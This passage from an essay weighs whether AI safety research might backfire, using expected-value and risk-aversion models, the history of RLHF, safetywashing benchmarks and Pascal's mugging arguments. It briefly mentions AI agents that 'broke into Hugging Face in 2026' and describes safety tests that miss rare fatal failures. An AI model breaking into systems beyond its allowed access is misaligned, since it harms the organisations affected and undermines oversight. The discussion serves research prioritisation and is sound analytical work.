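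The defaults are also not Rethink Priorities' considered opinion. One of the developers told users to put "very little trust" in them, because the team had meant to base them on the best evidence but couldn't agree on the numbers. Some of the defaults were odd. For example, the large AI project, with a budget of at least $8 billion, was more likely than the small one to have no effect. A user objected that more money should make both success and backfire more likely, and a developer agreed. Rethink Priorities (2026) has since launched a fund that uses newer modelling of risk attitudes and other uncertainties to divide donations between causes.

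### When the expected effect turns negative

The risk of backfire reduces the small project's average effect only slightly because, in the model, failures are much smaller than successes. If a success is worth 1, the average effect is 0.7 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.61, compared with 0.70 if bad effects did no harm. If harm and benefit are the same size, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, or 40% of what a model with only good effects would give. If the harm is *h* times the benefit, the average is 0.7 − 0.3*h*, which is negative when *h* is above 2.33.

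| Chance that an effect is good | Expected gain when harm equals benefit, compared with good effects only | Harm ÷ benefit at which the expected gain is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 40% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 80% | 9 |
| 95% | 90% | 19 |

The 96.4% chance of no effect shrinks the expected benefit and the expected harm by the same proportion, so it can make a project's expected effect negligible without changing whether that effect is good or bad.

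Hazem suggested a version for his own calculator in which each doubling of staff has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%. The average is an 8% cut, so a career has four fifths of the value it would have if the 10% cut were certain.

The discount can still change how research compares with other causes. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on Rethink Priorities' results, Clatterbuck (2024) described a report by her colleague Laura Duffy that counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. Duffy found that a project has to remove more than about 0.015 percentage points of risk per $1 billion to be clearly better than malaria nets, which she defined as ten times as good. At a 1% risk and 5% per doubling, the doubling model gives 0.021 points, but a 30% chance of equally large harm reduces this to 0.0084 points, which is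 below Duffy's threshold.

A project that removed a hundred times as much risk would pass either way. This is why Clatterbuck says that very effective projects can withstand a fair chance of backfire, but that this chance becomes extremely important for projects with more realistic effects.

The 70% chance that an effect is good may also vary with the stakes. Rethink Priorities' model draws each input independently, and its developers warn that if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly through space, their expected value could be massively negative. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or 100, and that harm and benefit are equal in size. If an effect is good 70% of the time in both futures, its expected value is 0.4 × 50.5, or about 20. If it is good 95% of the time in the small future and 45% of the time in the large one, the average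 is still 70%, but the expected value is (0.5 × 0.9 × 1) − (0.5 × 0.1 × 100), or about −4.6.

### How safety research could do harm

Safety research can do harm most directly by making AI easier to sell. Suppose a developer counts only its own losses from a catastrophe and releases a system only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 10%. Without safety research, the chance is 15%, and the developer doesn't release the system. With the research, the chance falls to 8%, and the developer releases it, exposing the public to a risk it would not otherwise have faced. If the developer would have released the system at 15% anyway, the same research is a benefit because it lowers the risk.

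Research can also give false confidence. A company or a regulator may conclude that a model is ready because it passed a test that catches common failures but misses a rare, fatal one. This is more likely if dangerous behaviour appears suddenly as systems become more capable, because methods that worked on every earlier model could then fail without the warning that gradually worsening failures would give.

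Some people who enter the field to work on safety end up making AI more capable, using skills they learned in a safety programme. The four leading companies employ more than 11,000 people, ten times McAleese's count of the safety field, so one more person increases their workforce by a much smaller percentage. A training programme that loses a third of its graduates to capability work could therefore still do good overall, unless speeding up capability work by 1% does far more harm than enlarging the safety effort by 1% does good.

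Finally, weak research can crowd out better research. If a funder's new project is worth 1 but takes staff from another that would have been worth 1.5, the field loses 0.5, even though the new project works. A line of research can also be hard to stop once people have jobs and reputations in it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees harm as the usual danger of safety research. In a comment on Hazem's post, he wrote that all the difficulty lies in making one's impact positive rather than negative. In his view, even nonsense does harm because it takes up attention, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage people to believe the problem is nearly solved.

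This is almost the opposite of a 96.4% chance of no effect. But a distraction can do only limited damage. If a hundred researchers each spend an hour on a useless paper, they lose a twentieth of a researcher-year in total. Exaggeration is more dangerous, because one widely believed claim could affect a decision about releasing a model.

Michael Dickens, commenting on the same post, said much past safety research had probably been harmful because it made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up development. He would have preferred more theoretical work with no direct commercial use. He was less sure that empirical work on current models crowds out more important long-term research. Hazem asked how to put this into the calculator, but Dickens thought the numbers mattered less than having a theory. He advised people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why past safety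 work did harm and how they will avoid doing the same.

### Did safety methods speed up AI products?

The main case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to language models. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, later that year.

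So a method with roots in safety research made a commercial product better. It is harder to say how much the method sped up AI development. Christiano has argued that the effect was small, because developers could have got much of the same improvement by training models to imitate good examples, and would soon have found something like human feedback themselves. We can tell from ChatGPT's success that companies found the method useful, but not what they would have done without it.

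Suppose the method did bring dangerous AI forward by six months. At its 2025 size, the field would lose about 550 researcher-years of safety work. Under the doubling model, losing that much from a total of 5,600 makes the remaining risk about 0.7% higher. A method that removed more than 0.7% of the risk would make up for that loss, though governments would also have six months less to prepare. The commercial boom may also have helped safety by drawing in researchers and giving them more capable models to study.

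*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, provides a different kind of evidence. They combined models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general capability and checked how closely it correlated with scores on safety benchmarks. For many of the safety benchmarks the correlation was high, so a developer could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. This is evidence that some safety research measures the wrong thing, and perhaps that developers would have made the same progress anyway, but it doesn't show that the research made models more capable.

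Later results suggest that greater capability doesn't generally make models safer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were far more capable than the models in the 2024 study. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study made small models behave better without needing larger ones. But a model that invents fewer facts and resists malicious instructions is a better product, so even an improvement in safety alone can bring in customers.

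### The case that safety research is robustly positive

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, listed work on AI safety among "robustly positive actions", which help regardless of whether it is better for superintelligent AI to arrive early or late. He was much less sure that changing the arrival date would help. A delay gives researchers more time, but it also means humanity faces engineered pathogens and other dangers for longer without the help of a well-aligned superintelligence.

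He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. But if research also brings superintelligence forward, it leaves less time for later research. By these estimates, and leaving other dangers aside, a year of the whole field's work does harm only if it brings superintelligence forward by more than a year.

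That answer is reassuring for the field as a whole, but it leaves each researcher little margin. McAleese's 2025 count includes 604 technical researchers, so the average researcher contributes about 1/600 of the year's progress. That person's work does more harm than good if it brings superintelligence forward by more than about 14 hours. Most research surely doesn't have that effect, but a training method that every developer adopts could easily have it.

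The two sides therefore disagree more about particular kinds of safety research than about safety research in general. Dickens's objection is strongest against methods that improve today's products and that developers would have found anyway. It hardly applies to an outside investigation of an accident or to a test that shows a model is dangerous. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) took a similar middle position. They consider alignment work important for safety and business, but they describe four problems that could make it counterproductive, and they advise public institutions to support specifically work that reduces accidents or misuse.

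Whether alignment research does harm also depends on how hard alignment is. If current methods are nearly good enough, more research on them probably lowers the risk enough to justify a small acceleration. If those methods can't work on superintelligent systems, the same research adds little safety but still helps sell AI products. So people who are pessimistic about alignment have more reason to fear that alignment research does harm.

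### Two kinds of risk aversion

Everything so far has used expected value, which treats a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives as equal to saving ten for certain. Many people would rather save the ten. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares several kinds of risk aversion, some of which strengthen the case for AI safety work while others weaken it.

A donor may dislike the risk that their own money achieves nothing or does harm. This is called difference-making risk aversion. One formula for it starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring makes unlikely gains count for less. For the small AI project, with a success worth 1 and a failure worth −0.3, the formula gives

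−0.3 + (0.3 × 0.9892²) + (1 × 0.0252²) = −0.006

The project's expected value was +0.022, but under this formula it looks worse than doing nothing. A donor who uses the formula would need at least a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to give up saving ten for certain. In Duffy's informal poll, about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5%. Even if the formula is adjusted to require only a 5% chance, the project's value is slightly negative.

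More reliable projects keep most of their value under this kind of aversion. If a project has a 90% chance of having some effect and a 90% chance that the effect is good, the squared formula gives 0.60, not far below the project's expected value of 0.78.

A donor may instead dislike bad states of the world, whoever causes or prevents them. Suppose the world is worth 100 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, and the chance of survival is 90%. Squaring the probability to reflect this aversion makes the prospect worth 81. Raising the chance of survival to 90.1% makes it worth 81.18, a gain of 0.18, compared with a gain of 0.10 in expected value. This kind of aversion makes preventing a catastrophe more attractive. It also doesn't penalise the project for uncertainty about whether it helps or harms, because only the net change in the chance of survival counts.

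Clatterbuck reports the same split. Some risk-averse models favour existential risk work more robustly than expected value does, while others favour causes such as global health. In one run with the default settings, a large AI project gained 154 healthy life-years per $1,000 in expectation, but from −56 to 154 under different forms of risk aversion. The range for a good global health programme was only 31 to 39. According to *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, campaigns for better treatment of chickens were not the worst option under any of the approaches.

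*Better difference-making views* points out that caring about one's own difference tends to favour doing nothing, because almost any action could backfire unforeseeably. An action might prevent one tornado and cause another, leaving the overall chance of a tornado the same, yet the formula would still count the possible harm against the action. The person at risk from tornadoes has no reason to care who caused them. Donors who want to help others, and not just to have made a difference themselves, therefore have good reason to prefer the version about states of the world.

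### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a reward big enough to make paying worthwhile in expectation. Most people think it would be foolish to pay, and critics say that working on AI safety for the sake of a vast future is foolish for the same reason.

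In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) explains that what matters is the probability that you make the difference, which can be low even when the overall risk is high. The common reply that the risk from AI isn't tiny therefore misses the point. Suppose God will flip a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to guarantee heaven in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to believe the stranger.

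The gap between the two is smaller for governments. A reply to Thornley's essay notes that if the risk is high, the United States or the world as a whole could plausibly do something about it, so asking a government to act isn't a Pascal's mugging. A single researcher can't assume that they could do something about the risk.

Thornley thinks an individual's chance is high enough, partly because most people are only about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. The doubling model gives a lower figure, a 1.3-in-a-million chance that a researcher-year makes the difference if the risk is 10%. The small project in Rethink Priorities' model has a net chance of about half that.

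People often act on chances like these. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that society routinely guards against one-in-a-million risks. Its main example is aviation. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots keep practising for it, and nobody thinks they are wrong to. Voters act on even smaller chances. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average vote in the 2008 American presidential election had a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding it, about an eightieth of the figure for a researcher-year.

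The comparison with aviation is imperfect because airlines make millions of flights. Over that many flights, a precaution that rarely matters is almost certain to save someone, and investigators can check whether it did. Humanity may get only one chance with AI, with no record of earlier attempts to learn from. The comparison with voting is also imperfect, because voting takes little time, while research can take up a whole career.

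Another reply to Thornley addresses the first of these problems by adding up people instead of flights. If each of 10,000 people has a tiny chance of making the difference, together they may have a substantial one, and it would be strange for none of them to act because each chance is small. In the doubling model, 10,000 more researcher-years would lower a 10% risk to about 9.3%, a 1-in-140 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is much too large to count as Pascal's mugging.

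This works only if most of the contributions do more good than harm. Voters' mistakes in an election can cancel each other out, but researchers who share a mistaken theory will err in the same direction. If their approach speeds up dangerous systems more than it protects people, 10,000 of them will do far more harm than one.
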